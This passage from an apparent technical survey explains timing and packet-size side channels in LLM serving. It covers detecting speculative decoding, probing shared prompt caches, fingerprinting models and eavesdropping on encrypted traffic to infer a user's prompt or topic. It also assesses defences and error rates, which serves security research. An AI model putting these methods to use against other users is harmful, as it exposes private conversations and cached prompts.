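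An outsider could run a more active test by adding text that makes the target model reject more of the drafter's guesses. Jones and colleagues found that suffixes built for one drafter partly worked on others. But their strongest suffixes also changed the answers, so a slowdown might reflect harder text instead of rejected guesses.

Searches found no easy-versus-hard test on a commercial model released in 2025 or 2026. Jones and colleagues' October 2026 review of side channels from speculative decoding cited only work by Carlini and Nasr and by Wei and colleagues. Epoch AI's measurements cover recent models but stop at the first token, before speculation can speed up the rest of the answer. The GPT-4 results are a poor guide to current services because providers change how they run their models. In 2024, for example, a timing pattern that Carlini and Nasr had recorded for GPT-3.5 suddenly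 became useless after a month.

### Why a negative result proves little

A service may have a drafter but not use it during the test. The model-hosting company Baseten writes in its handbook (*5.2 Speculative Decoding*) that operators must turn speculation off when they process large batches of requests. Red Hat (2026), however, found that an EAGLE-3 drafter sped up OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at every load up to 200 simultaneous requests and cut the cost of output on programming tasks by 19.4%. A busy service may or may not be speculating, so a tester should repeat the test at quiet times.

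The service may also hide the bursts by releasing tokens at a steady pace, or its drafter may perform about equally well on all the chosen prompts. A test with few prompts could easily miss the difference with a drafter like EAGLE-3, whose yield varies little between tasks.

An observer who can see bursts may still be unable to tell their maximum size. The maximum changes if the server varies the length of its drafts, as DeepSeek's does, and bursts may rarely reach it if the drafts are long. Doubleword's *Adaptive speculative decoding* reports tests on an open Qwen3.6 model in which DFlash drafted 16 tokens per cycle but produced only about 3.4. If the acceptance rate were constant, the target model would accept the whole draft in fewer than 2% of cycles, so ordinary answers might show few or no bursts of the maximum size.

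An outsider also has economic reasons to expect speculative decoding before running any test. Erdil estimates that, at an 80% acceptance rate and the same cost per token, it raises throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3 405B. He concludes that providers without it would struggle to compete on speed or price.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tester starts out 80% confident that a service speculates. A full test, including the analysis of bursts, detects speculation 60% of the time when it is present and wrongly reports it 5% of the time when it is absent. After a negative result, the probability of speculation is

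(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 63%

A positive result would raise the probability to 98%. GPT-4's equal speeds in June 2023 call for the same caution, because they are consistent with ordinary decoding but also with a drafter that was inactive during the test or had little effect on those prompts.

### Recovering the drafter's settings

An outsider who knows which method a service uses can learn some of its settings by sending carefully chosen prompts. Wei and colleagues recovered two settings of lookahead decoding from the number of tokens produced in each cycle. They tested a research version of the method on their own hardware, not a commercial service.

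For each starting token, lookahead decoding caches up to G candidate continuations, each N − 1 tokens long. When the starting token appears again, the target model checks these continuations and keeps the best match. In this version, a cycle can therefore produce at most N − 1 tokens.

To find N, Wei and colleagues asked the model to repeat the letter "A" 60 times. Nearly every guess succeeds on such repetitive text, so the largest burst soon reaches the limit. They observed maximum bursts of 3, 4 and 5 tokens when N was 4, 5 and 6, respectively.

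To find G, they asked the model to repeat a series of phrases that all began with "I run", such as "I run to the grocery shop" and "I run as fast as cars". The cache stores a different continuation of "run" for each phrase and, when full, discards the one that has gone unused the longest. With G set to 3, the cache could hold the continuations of two or three phrases, and the guesses kept succeeding after the first few tokens.

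Adding a fourth phrase made the guess after "run" fail every time, which produced a single-token cycle at every seventh token. Storing the fourth phrase's continuation pushed out the first phrase's, which was needed next. Storing the first phrase's again pushed out the second's, and so on, so the needed continuation was always missing. The largest number of phrases without these regular misses equals G.

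The same reasoning applies to other drafters, but an outsider has to know the method to interpret the numbers. If OpenAI's groups of three tokens came from an ordinary drafter whose guesses all succeeded, the drafter was proposing two tokens per cycle. If they came from this version of lookahead decoding, N was 4. If they came from buffering, the group size would reflect how the service batched tokens for sending.

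### What providers report

Some providers return counts of accepted and rejected predictions with each answer. OpenAI's *Predicted Outputs* describes a feature for developers who already know most of the answer, for example when making a small change to a code file. The developer sends the expected text with the prompt. OpenAI then reports how many tokens in that text the model accepted and rejected, in the fields `accepted_prediction_tokens` and `rejected_prediction_tokens`. The feature covers only the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 series.

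OpenAI's Steve Coffey confirmed that the company uses this text for speculative decoding, in remarks that the software developer Simon Willison published in November 2024. Willison ran one of OpenAI's examples with and without a prediction. The prediction cut the time from 5.2 to 3.3 seconds, with 49 tokens accepted and 107 rejected. It also raised the cost from 0.16 to 0.27 cents, because OpenAI charges for rejected tokens as if they were part of the answer. The reported number of output tokens includes the rejected ones, so a tester must subtract them before using it to compare answer lengths.

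These counts show that OpenAI can check drafted text on those models, but not whether it uses its own drafter on ordinary requests. Without a prediction, Willison's accepted count was zero. The documentation for OpenAI's Java library, *Class CompletionUsage.CompletionTokensDetails*, defines both fields as counts of tokens in the customer's prediction, so a hidden drafter could be active while both read zero. The same limitation applies to Cerebras and Microsoft, which report these two fields for predicted outputs on their own services.

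Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discloses more. On dedicated deployments, where a customer has hardware to itself, it returns the number of tokens generated through speculation and the acceptance rates, and lists matches with customer-supplied text separately. A customer who streams the answer can request the full set of measurements in the last message of the stream, according to the company's *Performance Metrics Overview*. These customers do not need to infer speculation from timing.

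Operators who run vLLM can offer similar information. NVIDIA's *Per-Request Speculative-Decoding Acceptance* describes an option that adds the number of drafted and accepted tokens to each answer. The option's detailed setting lists these counts for every cycle, which gives the customer the sequence that an outsider would otherwise have to reconstruct from delays. A server may still be speculating if the counts are missing, because the operator has to turn the option on, and NVIDIA's Dynamo software currently removes the data when it sits between vLLM and the customer.

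vLLM also keeps running totals of drafted and accepted tokens for the whole server, including how often guesses succeed at each position in the draft. Operators use them to monitor performance. An outsider could read them only if the operator made the monitoring page public.

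## What else does timing reveal about how a service is run?

Timing can also show whether a service reuses earlier prompts, which model it runs, roughly how large that model is and how many tokens an answer contains. A test for speculative decoding compares easy and hard text on one service. Tests for these other properties vary other things, such as prompt length or what the service has processed before. Several use only the time to first token, which ends before speculation begins.

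### Stored prompts

The first token arrives sooner when the service has cached the beginning of the prompt. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, explain that vLLM stores cached results in blocks of 16 tokens and labels each block with a code computed from its tokens and the previous block's label. A new prompt can therefore reuse blocks only up to the first difference, so changing the first word prevents any reuse.

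A customer can test for such a cache by sending a long prompt of random words twice and comparing the two times to first token. The random words make it very unlikely that anyone has sent the prompt before, so a consistently faster second response points to a cache. The customer can then test whether accounts share the cache by sending the second copy from an unrelated account.

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) cites an audit that found cache sharing between users on 7 of 17 commercial APIs. Providers then restricted sharing to a single account, such as an organisation or workspace. Customers of a reseller may still share a cache, because the reseller can send all their requests through one account.

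Prompt caching produces a different timing signal from speculative decoding. When the beginning of a prompt is cached, the whole answer arrives earlier by a fixed amount, but the later delays between tokens don't change. The speedup depends on whether someone has sent the same text recently, not on how predictable the text is.

In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured when the timing gap is large enough to detect. On models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size and the length of the cached beginning, since both increase the work the cache saves. The smallest model showed almost no gap. Llama 2 7B showed a smaller gap on an Nvidia H100 chip than on the older, slower A100. The gap also shrank as the server received more requests per second, because time spent in queues outweighed the time saved.

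*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) found that most of the timing signal disappeared as soon as the server had some extra load. The experiment used a live vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and artificial clients added requests to real users' traffic. The table gives the effect size (Cohen's d), the difference between the average cached and uncached times divided by their typical spread.

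| Artificial clients | Effect size | Pairs in which the cached prompt was faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63.3% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61.0% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 58.7% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The differences between two, four and eight clients were too small to distinguish from chance. The effect size fell from 3.42 to 0.51 when two machines ran the model together. Two trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

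Repetition can recover some of the lost accuracy. If the pairs were independent, a majority vote over nine of them would be right about 98% of the time without the artificial clients and 80% of the time with two of those clients. A customer who only wants to know whether a cache exists can repeat the test with a new text for each pair. But an attacker testing a guess about someone else's prompt cannot easily repeat it, because the first attempt stores the guessed text, which makes later attempts fast even if the guess was wrong.

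Load is still not reliable protection. The server can process only a limited number of tokens in each step, so saving work on one request lets every request queued behind it finish earlier. In Sun and Xiao's experiments on an Nvidia L40S chip, having the first 1,024 tokens of a request cached let all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

Sun and Xiao's attacker sends a guess in the middle of a burst of other requests, each asking for a single token, and counts the steps in which those requests finish. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the rate at which it correctly reports that a text is cached minus the rate at which it wrongly does so. With recorded traffic using up to half the server's capacity, a single burst gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Abu Bakar's results therefore apply to attackers who time only their own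 guess, and a better method can succeed on a busy server.

The simplest defence is to include an account-specific value in each block's label, so that prompts from other accounts never match. This gives up the savings from sharing between accounts. In *Isonomy*, separating accounts kept 95% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing on some workloads, but only 80% on one where accounts had more text in common.

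Pennas and colleagues propose separating users only when several of them reuse the beginning of a prompt in a suspicious way. This allowed up to 70% more reuse than full separation. However, Sun and Xiao found that the method's ownership records created a new leak, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) keep the shared cache but delay suspicious answers so that they look uncached. They delay every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the tokens behind it in a burst. The gaps between tokens, and any sign of speculation in them, therefore stay the same. Hiding the timing of the guess also does not stop an attacker who times the requests queued behind it.

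### Which model is answering

A reseller might advertise one model and secretly pass requests to another. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could detect this from the delays between tokens.

The researchers first ran 16 open models with one to nine billion parameters on the same Nvidia graphics card. The average inter-token delay ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 1B to 9.9 milliseconds for Gemma 2 9B. Larger models in the same family were generally slower, and some models' delays were more regular than others'. But when a computer in Sweden contacted the models in Qatar, packets arrived 57 to 176 milliseconds apart on average. The variation was at least as large as the differences between models, so a person could no longer tell the models apart by looking at the distributions of delays.

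A trained classifier did better. Alhazbi and colleagues divided the traffic into half-second windows and calculated 36 statistics for each, including the regularity of the delays and how they related to packet sizes. They then collected about 3,000 seconds of traffic from each of ten commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2, on the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

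The classifier's reported F1 score was 85% on a different day, 74% from a different country and 71% through a virtual private network, compared with roughly 10% for random guessing. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's samples it identifies.

The classifier also used packet sizes, so these scores do not show that timing alone can identify a model. Each company's website packages its text differently, so the classifier may have partly recognised the company's servers. Most of its errors were between models from the same company, which fits this explanation. Timing also depends on the hardware. The open models were about ten times slower on an ordinary processor than on the graphics card, so a provider that changes its chips can change the fingerprint without changing the model.

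A test that identifies a model by its timing should keep the text fixed and vary the model, unlike a test for speculation, which varies the text on one model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) separates the effects of model and text this way, using the same prompt for every model when it identifies models. Speculation makes this control more important because a drafter's bursts become part of the fingerprint, so a fingerprint recorded while a model writes code may fit the same model poorly when it writes a story.

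### How large the model is

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's size from information that commercial APIs may still provide. Their method, NightVision, estimates the hidden dimension (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token), the depth (how many layers it has) and the total number of parameters, using timing only for the last two.

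NightVision finds the hidden dimension from probabilities. At the end of each run, the model converts its internal representation into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W × h

Here h is a list of d numbers (d is the hidden dimension), W is a fixed table of weights, and z is the resulting list of scores. Each list has one score per token in the vocabulary, usually far more than d, but every list is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. Someone who collects the lists for many prompts can therefore find d by counting how many are linearly independent.

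Earlier attacks obtained the scores through a setting that let customers raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens, and major providers have since removed or restricted it. NightVision needs only the probability of the token the model picks. Its prompts are strange strings of characters that make almost any next token possible. It samples each prompt many times and keeps a set of tokens that appeared under all the prompts it retains.

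The timing part of NightVision measures the time to first token. If two models have the same hidden dimension, the one with twice as many layers needs about twice as much computation to process a prompt. Once NightVision has estimated the hidden dimension, it can therefore use the prefill time to estimate the depth and the number of parameters.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models. Its average error for the hidden dimension was 23%, and the estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least three billion parameters, the average error for depth and parameter count was about 53% when the hidden dimension was accurate. An error of that size would put the estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model off by about 37 billion parameters. The method can distinguish a small model from a very large one but cannot reliably distinguish models of similar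 size.

The probability part is also expensive. For models with billions of parameters, it takes more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The timing part uses ten million tokens, which would cost $10 at the same price.

Timing can also mislead, because a fast response might come from a small model, a faster chip or a cached prompt. A tester can rule out caching by sending new text, but usually does not know which chips the service uses.

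### How long the answer is

When each token takes about the same time, the total time shows roughly how many tokens an answer contains:

total time ≈ time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per token

Timing can reveal how many tokens an answer contains even if the service does not stream. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) uses this token count to infer the content of the service's answer to a user. The attacker sees the encrypted traffic, knows what task the user is doing and can send requests to the same service in advance.

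The attack on translation works because tokenizers split some languages into more tokens than others. Suppose a service takes 50 milliseconds per token and sends a 300-byte translation after 3 seconds. If we ignore the wait for the first token, the translation contains about 60 tokens, averaging 5 bytes each. A translation of the same size that takes 6 seconds contains about 120 tokens, averaging 2.5 bytes each, which suggests a different language. The attacker also compares the length of the translation with that of the original.

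Zhang and colleagues recorded 1,000 translations into each of 13 languages, or ten for a model called Tower, which supports fewer. They then matched groups of a user's requests to the resulting profiles to guess the language. Over a network, their average precision (the share of guesses for a language that were correct) was 83.2% for Tower, 81.3% for MBart50 and 75.8% for M2M100.

The same method can reveal a classifier's answer. A model that labels a text and explains its choice may write longer explanations for some labels than for others. In a test over the internet on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues inferred the label correctly 74.7% of the time. The method fails if every label gets an explanation of about the same length.

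Speculation makes the token count harder to estimate because it changes the time per token. In the earlier worked example, easy text took 17.9 milliseconds per token and hard text took 36.4. An answer that takes 3.6 seconds after the first token could therefore contain about 200 easy tokens or 100 hard ones. A short answer can also be mistaken for a fast one, so Carlini and Nasr timed a fixed number of tokens in their GPT-4 test.

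### What other customers are doing

Request batching makes the speed of each answer depend on other customers' requests, and it also lets an outsider measure part of the server's configuration. When a burst of requests reaches an idle server, the first tokens of the responses arrive in groups, one group per step. If the prompts are 512 tokens long and the first tokens arrive in groups of four, the server probably processes about 2,048 tokens per step, which is vLLM's default on the L40S chip that Sun and Xiao used.

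Speculation gives customers another way to affect one another's response times, because requests in a batch wait for one another's drafts. Kozyrakis points out that a request benefits only if its own drafts succeed. If an ordinary step took 30 milliseconds and a step with drafts took 45, a request would have to average more than 1.5 tokens per step to finish sooner with drafts. In one step with 112 requests, SGLang's default speculation raised throughput by 13% but made 26% of the requests slower than with ordinary decoding.

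Kozyrakis's controller, Cadence, limits how much drafting can delay each request. In the high-load test described earlier, it reduced the share of slowed requests from 31.4% to 0.53%. It is meant to share the benefits of speculation more fairly, but smaller delays would also give other customers less to measure.

A longer step may reveal nothing about another customer's text. If the server drafts the same number of tokens for every request, a step's duration depends mainly on the number and length of the requests in the batch. It could also depend on their content if the server drafts more tokens where it predicts they will be accepted, as DeepSeek's does, or if a copying drafter proposes tokens only when it finds a match.

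In a scheme called SSD, the drafter prepares its next draft while the target model is still checking the current one. It must therefore guess which token the target model will add at the end of the cycle. A wrong guess for any request makes the drafter start again for the whole batch. If each guess fails independently with probability p, at least one fails in a batch of B requests with probability

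1 − (1 − p)ᴮ

*When Parallel Drafter Meets Parallel Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that, on Qwen3-14B, 29% to 32% of steps had to restart when the server handled one chat request, and 91% to 96% when it handled 16 at once. In a batch of two, a customer whose own text was very easy to predict might be able to attribute most of the restarts to the other customer. In a batch of 16, almost every step restarts, so a restart reveals little about any one request.

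No published study appears to have tested whether one customer can learn about another's text from how drafts affect a step their requests share. The closest demonstration is Sun and Xiao's attack on queued requests, but it exploited cached prompts and ran on their own servers.

In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao also tested whether one request affects the timing of others on commercial services, using Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They sent a burst of short requests alongside either a very short prompt or one of at least 98,000 tokens. The short requests' first-token times did not differ between the two cases by more than measurement noise, possibly because the services spread requests over many machines. The test measured only first tokens, so it does not show whether drafts for one customer affect the timing of later tokens for another customer on the same machine.

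## What can an eavesdropper learn from the delays between tokens?

An eavesdropper who has recorded the delays in a service's answers to certain prompts can often tell which of those prompts a user has sent. The delays also give some indication of a conversation's topic. Carlini and Nasr demonstrated both in 2024, first on open systems and then on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their tests allowed only a few possible answers, all about equally common. A classifier with the same accuracy could produce mostly false alarms when searching ordinary traffic for a rare topic.

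### Recording and matching delays

In the first phase of the attack, the attacker sends the service two prompts, A and B, about 100 times each and records the delays between tokens. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the prompts apart by these delays. A threshold on the average delay is enough if one prompt consistently gets faster answers. For subtler differences, Carlini and Nasr used a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of measurements as a blend of several bell curves. This model suits speculative decoding because the delays form clusters, very short within a burst and longer between cycles.

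In the second phase, the victim sends either A or B. The attacker records when the encrypted packets arrive and calculates how well the delays fit each signature. A natural score is

score = log P(delays | B) − log P(delays | A)

where P(delays | B) is the probability of these delays if the prompt was B. A positive score points to B and a negative score to A. The attacker can also ignore scores close to zero, which leaves some answers unclassified but reduces mistakes.

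The earlier example of easy and hard text shows how weak evidence adds up. Easy text yielded 3.36 tokens per cycle, so if each token travels in its own packet, about 30% of the delays are long pauses between cycles and 70% are short. Hard text yielded 1.65 tokens per cycle, so about 61% of the delays are long and 39% are short. A short delay is therefore 1.78 times as likely on easy text as on hard text, while a long delay is 2.04 times as likely on hard text. If a victim's first ten delays include seven short ones and three long ones, they favour easy text by a factor of

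1.78⁷ / 2.04³ ≈ 7

Another ten delays in the same proportions would raise the factor to more than 40. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats the delays as independent, and delays within a burst are not.

The table lists the main results that Carlini and Nasr obtained by passive observation.

| System | What the attacker had to distinguish | Accuracy | Random guessing | Packet sizes used? |
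|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open methods | Two prompts | Nearly 100% | 50% | No |
| Five open methods | Medical or coding conversations | 89.5% to 99.8% | 50% | No |
| GPT-3.5 through the API | Two prompts | 94.7% | 50% | No |
| Claude 3 Opus through the API | Two prompts | 60% | 50% | No |
| Claude 3 Opus through the API | Two prompts | 100% | 50% | Yes, to count tokens |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Medical or programming questions | 79% and 82% | 50% | Yes |
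| ChatGPT website, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Ten languages | 49% and 48% | 10% | Yes |

### Tests on open systems

Carlini and Nasr ran FastChat, an open-source program for serving language models, behind an encrypted connection and placed a simulated victim on a separate cloud machine. The eavesdropper kept only the packets' arrival times. The tests covered five data-dependent methods, including speculative decoding and Medusa. In the two-prompt test, the attacker requested 150 tokens of output so that it could not identify the prompt from the length of the answer.

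The two prompts asked for 50 random numbers and for the first 50 numbers in order. The attack almost always identified the right prompt with all five methods, but this pair is close to ideal for an attacker because counting is among the easiest text to predict and random digits are among the hardest. A real eavesdropper would also rarely know that a message must be one of two exact sentences.

The second test came closer to ordinary use. The simulated user described either symptoms or a programming task and asked for help. ChatGPT then wrote the user's replies for up to eight further rounds. Carlini and Nasr trained the classifier on one set of conversations and tested it on another, so it could not succeed merely by recognising conversations from its training.

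Accuracy increased considerably as the conversations got longer, because each answer added more delays. In the long conversations, it ranged from 89.5% to 99.8% across the five methods. Carlini and Nasr warn against using these figures to rank the methods, since several methods needed specially trained models, so the underlying models differed.

The classifier may have learned to separate code from prose rather than programming from medicine. Code contains many predictable symbols and repeated names, and most drafters in the earlier measurements produced more tokens per cycle on it than on news summaries. A legal question or a request for a recipe might produce much the same delays as a medical question. Carlini and Nasr did not include such prompts, so their result does not show that delays can distinguish medical advice from other prose.

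*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* includes a harder test from 2026, with six categories of prompts: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each category and sent each prompt 100 times to each of ten open models. For each model, they trained a classifier on 48 of the 60 prompts and tested it on the other 12, rotating the prompts until each had been in the test set.

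With only eight measures of response timing, the classifiers identified the right category 55.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Timing can therefore reveal something about the kind of request even when the attacker has never recorded the exact prompt. When the classifiers also had packet sizes and other features of the response, they most often confused code with mathematics. Those two categories had the most similar average delays, so requests on different subjects can be hard to tell apart if the model answers them at a similar pace.

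The benchmark's researchers ran these models on their own server, and their experiment did not isolate speculative decoding. They note that their timing plots cannot separate token generation time from the effects of the serving software and the way it divides text into packets. The 55.4% is therefore evidence of a leak through timing, but not necessarily through a drafter.

### GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus

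For the commercial tests, Carlini and Nasr used the providers' APIs, which encrypt all requests. They collected 500 answers from each OpenAI model, 250 to each of two prompts, and trained the classifier on the delays. They then tested it on another 500 answers.

GPT-3.5 was the hardest of the tested OpenAI models to attack, yet the classifier distinguished a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers with 94.7% accuracy. When it accepted only answers with the clearest scores, it could identify about half of the relevant ones without a mistake. In the token-by-token plot described earlier, the two kinds of answer diverged only at about the 50th token, so a short answer from that model would have given an eavesdropper little evidence of which kind it was.

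The same attack initially reached only 60% on Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's latest and largest model, because each of the merged packets described earlier shifted everything that followed. Suppose the server merges the third and fourth tokens of one answer but not of another. The fifth packet then holds the sixth token of the first answer but the fifth token of the second, so a classifier that compares the two packets is comparing different places in the text.

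To correct for this, Carlini and Nasr counted the tokens in each packet from its size. The formatting around each token split the sizes into separate clusters for one token, two tokens and so on. They fitted a bell curve to each cluster and assigned each packet to the curve that gave its size the highest probability:

tokens in packet = the n that maximises P(size | μₙ, σₙ)

Here μₙ is the average size of a packet with n tokens, and σₙ is the spread around that average. If the averages were 150, 300 and 450 bytes and the spreads were equal, a packet of 310 bytes would count as two tokens. A few letters more or less in a word matter little compared with 150 bytes of formatting.

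An eavesdropper can use the sizes to restore the later delays to their correct positions, but not to tell when the server generated each token within a merged packet. With this correction, accuracy on the two prompts rose from 60% to 100%.

The Claude result therefore depends on packet sizes as well as delays, although the sizes were needed only to count tokens. If the server had sent every token separately, the delays would have lined up without this correction. If it had merged tokens and also hidden the packet sizes, the result would have been closer to the original 60%.

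### The ChatGPT website

Many people use ChatGPT through its website, where extra software between the model and the user can disturb the delays. Carlini and Nasr automated a web browser to test whether an attack could still work there. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for three-paragraph stories in ten popular languages, 300 times per language. For the topic test, they asked 40 medical and programming questions 20 times each. They recorded all traffic between the browser and Cloudflare, which relayed ChatGPT's answers.

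The Gaussian mixture model that had worked through the API now succeeded less than 30% of the time. That figure presumably refers to the ten languages, since random guessing between two topics would be right half the time. Carlini and Nasr replaced the model with a small convolutional neural network, a classifier that learns to detect short patterns in a sequence. They gave it packet sizes as well as delays, so neither website result in the table comes from timing alone.

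Packet sizes could explain much of the classifier's success at recognising languages. In the usual text encoding, most Russian letters take two bytes and most Chinese characters take three, while an English letter takes one. The tokenizer also splits languages differently, so packet sizes could differ between languages even if every delay were the same. The classifier recognised German, Russian and Chinese most easily. When Carlini and Nasr plotted GPT-4o's delays for different languages, the distributions differed only slightly. The order of the delays might contain more information than those distributions, but the classification experiment did not test delays and sizes separately.

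Carlini and Nasr ruled out the total length of the answer, the signal behind the translation attack by Zhang and colleagues, as an explanation for their result. They used only the first 400 packets of each answer and discarded answers with fewer. This makes the comparison fairer but limits the result to answers of at least 400 packets, or roughly 300 English words at one token per packet.

The roughly 80% accuracy at recognising topics might fall on new questions. Carlini and Nasr do not report keeping the test questions separate from the training questions, although they did so for conversations on the open systems. Each of the 40 questions was repeated 20 times, so a classifier could have learned to recognise individual questions rather than topics. However, the result came from a single message, and accuracy might be higher over a long conversation, where the open systems leaked considerably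 more.

### Why larger and newer models leaked more

The attack worked better on larger models within each family. Success was higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and increased with size from Claude 3 Haiku to Sonnet to Opus.

A likely reason is that a larger model takes longer for each run, so each run avoided by a good guess saves more time, while network noise stays about the same. If random network delays vary by 10 milliseconds, an eavesdropper can easily see a pause of 60 milliseconds between bursts but may miss one of 5 milliseconds. A provider also has more to gain from speculation on a slow model, because the drafter's running time is small in comparison. This explanation fits the results but does not prove that size was the cause, because each model may have run on different hardware with different settings, and the companies had not published the models' sizes.

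Success also increased over the three GPT-4 releases from June 2023 to April 2024, as did the speed difference between easy and hard prompts in the test for data-dependent inference. Carlini and Nasr had no direct measure of how much OpenAI had optimised each release, so they used the release date as a rough substitute. More optimisation of this kind makes the answer's timing depend more on the text, which gives a classifier more to learn from.

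That trend may not have continued after 2024. For example, a provider that replaced an older drafter with EAGLE-3 might make its service both faster and harder to attack, because EAGLE-3's speed varied less between kinds of text in the earlier measurements.

### How the attacks aged over a month

A timing signature is useful only while the service's delays stay similar. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers for four models on the first day of a month, then repeatedly ran the attack without retraining.

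The attacks on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet remained effective. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked well for most of the period, but after about a month its accuracy suddenly fell to chance, probably because OpenAI had changed the way it served the model. Accuracy on GPT-4 Turbo declined slowly, which is harder to explain. OpenAI might have been making frequent small changes, or the load from other users might have shifted.

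An attacker can replace ageing signatures by recording new ones. The training set for GPT-3.5 contained 500 answers. At 150 tokens each, they would total 75,000 tokens and cost 75 cents at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Someone who watches a victim continuously could afford to record a new set every day.

Changes to the service are a greater obstacle for an attacker who stores a victim's traffic and decides months later to analyse it. By then the service may no longer produce the delays the attacker needs for comparison, and the attacker cannot recreate them without recordings from the original period.

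Distance may cause similar problems. In the commercial tests, the training data and the victim's traffic came from the same setup, so their network conditions were similar. A real attacker may have to record signatures over a different connection. Alhazbi and colleagues found that moving to another country made their model identification less accurate, although their method also used packet sizes.

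### Searching for a rare topic

Even an attack that transfers perfectly to a new victim can be wrong most of the time when the topic is rare. Suppose that an eavesdropper monitors 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are medical, with a classifier that is right 80% of the time on both medical and other conversations. It correctly flags 80 of the medical ones. It also flags 20% of the other 9,900, which adds 1,980 false alarms. The precision, meaning the share of flagged conversations that really are medical, is

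80 / (80 + 1,980) ≈ 3.9%

The same classifier would have a precision of 80% in a test where half of the conversations were medical. The next table applies this calculation to three accuracies similar to those Carlini and Nasr reported, assuming that each accuracy holds for both kinds of conversation.

| Accuracy | Precision if 1 in 100 is medical | Precision if 5 in 100 are medical | Precision if half are medical |
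|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9% | 17.4% | 80% |
| 89.5% | 7.9% | 31.0% | 89.5% |
| 99.8% | 83.4% | 96.3% | 99.8% |

The middle column is closer to current use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare. OpenAI also reports that one in four regular users asks about healthcare every week. This category includes questions about insurance and bills, so it is broader than the symptoms in the timing tests. Learning that someone has asked a medical question therefore reveals much less than learning which illness they asked about. The timing tests did not try to identify the illness.

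The table may still overstate how well the attack works, because Carlini and Nasr measured false alarms on programming questions, not on the mix of letters, recipes, homework and small talk that a real service handles. If ordinary prose has similar timing to medical advice, the false-alarm rate could be far above 20%. A better test would compare the sensitive topic with varied background traffic, as McDonald and Bar Or later did in their attack with packet sizes and times.

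An eavesdropper can reduce false alarms by acting only on the clearest scores, but a small test cannot accurately measure a very low false-alarm rate. The GPT-3.5 classifier identified about half of the relevant answers with no false alarms, but the test had only about 250 answers to each prompt. With no false alarms in 250 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If a topic classifier had that false-alarm rate and caught half of the 100 medical conversations in the example, it would flag 50 conversations correctly and about 119 wrongly, for a precision of about 30%.

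Several observations of the same person can overcome a low starting probability. With the 80% classifier, a flag is four times as likely on a medical message as on any other, so each flag multiplies the odds by four. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, four flagged messages in a row would give

4⁴ / 99 = 256 / 99

which corresponds to a probability of 72%. This assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. In practice, an unusual writing style or subject could cause the same error in every message of a conversation. An active attacker who can make the victim's device repeat a question can gather evidence more quickly.

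The starting probability also depends on what the eavesdropper already knows. Someone who monitors a whole café has little reason to suspect any one customer, so most flags would be false. An employer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee's conversation is medical would become 80% confident after one flag from the same classifier.

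## What do packet sizes add to the delays?

When a server sends all the tokens from a cycle in one packet, the delays between packets reveal little, because every cycle takes about the same time. The packet sizes reveal more, because packets are larger when the target model accepts more of the draft. Wei and colleagues used packet sizes to work out which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They were right 74% to 100% of the time when the model's answers varied little, but much less often when the user's wording differed from the wording in the attacker's recordings.

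### From packet size to accepted guesses

Serving software usually passes tokens on as soon as they are ready. In vLLM, the `stream_interval` setting defaults to 1, which sends output immediately, while a larger value such as 10 holds tokens back and sends them together. With the default, the tokens from one cycle often leave in the same packet. A packet with n tokens from one cycle then means the target model accepted n − 1 guesses and added one token of its own.

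An observer has to estimate n from the size:

packet size = wrapper + total bytes of the tokens inside

In the earlier example, four cycles produced 5, 5, 2 and 5 tokens on an easy passage and 1, 1, 2 and 1 on a hard one. If the wrapper takes 100 bytes and a token averages 5 bytes, the packets are 125, 125, 110 and 125 bytes for the easy passage and 105, 105, 110 and 105 bytes for the hard one.

The estimate is rough because tokens differ in length. The two tokens in "of the" take up less space than the single token "symptoms". Wei and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.747 between packet size and the number of tokens under lookahead decoding. Squaring this gives 0.56, so the number of tokens accounts for just over half of the variation in size. Fingerprinting can work without exact counts as long as the same answer produces similar sizes each time.

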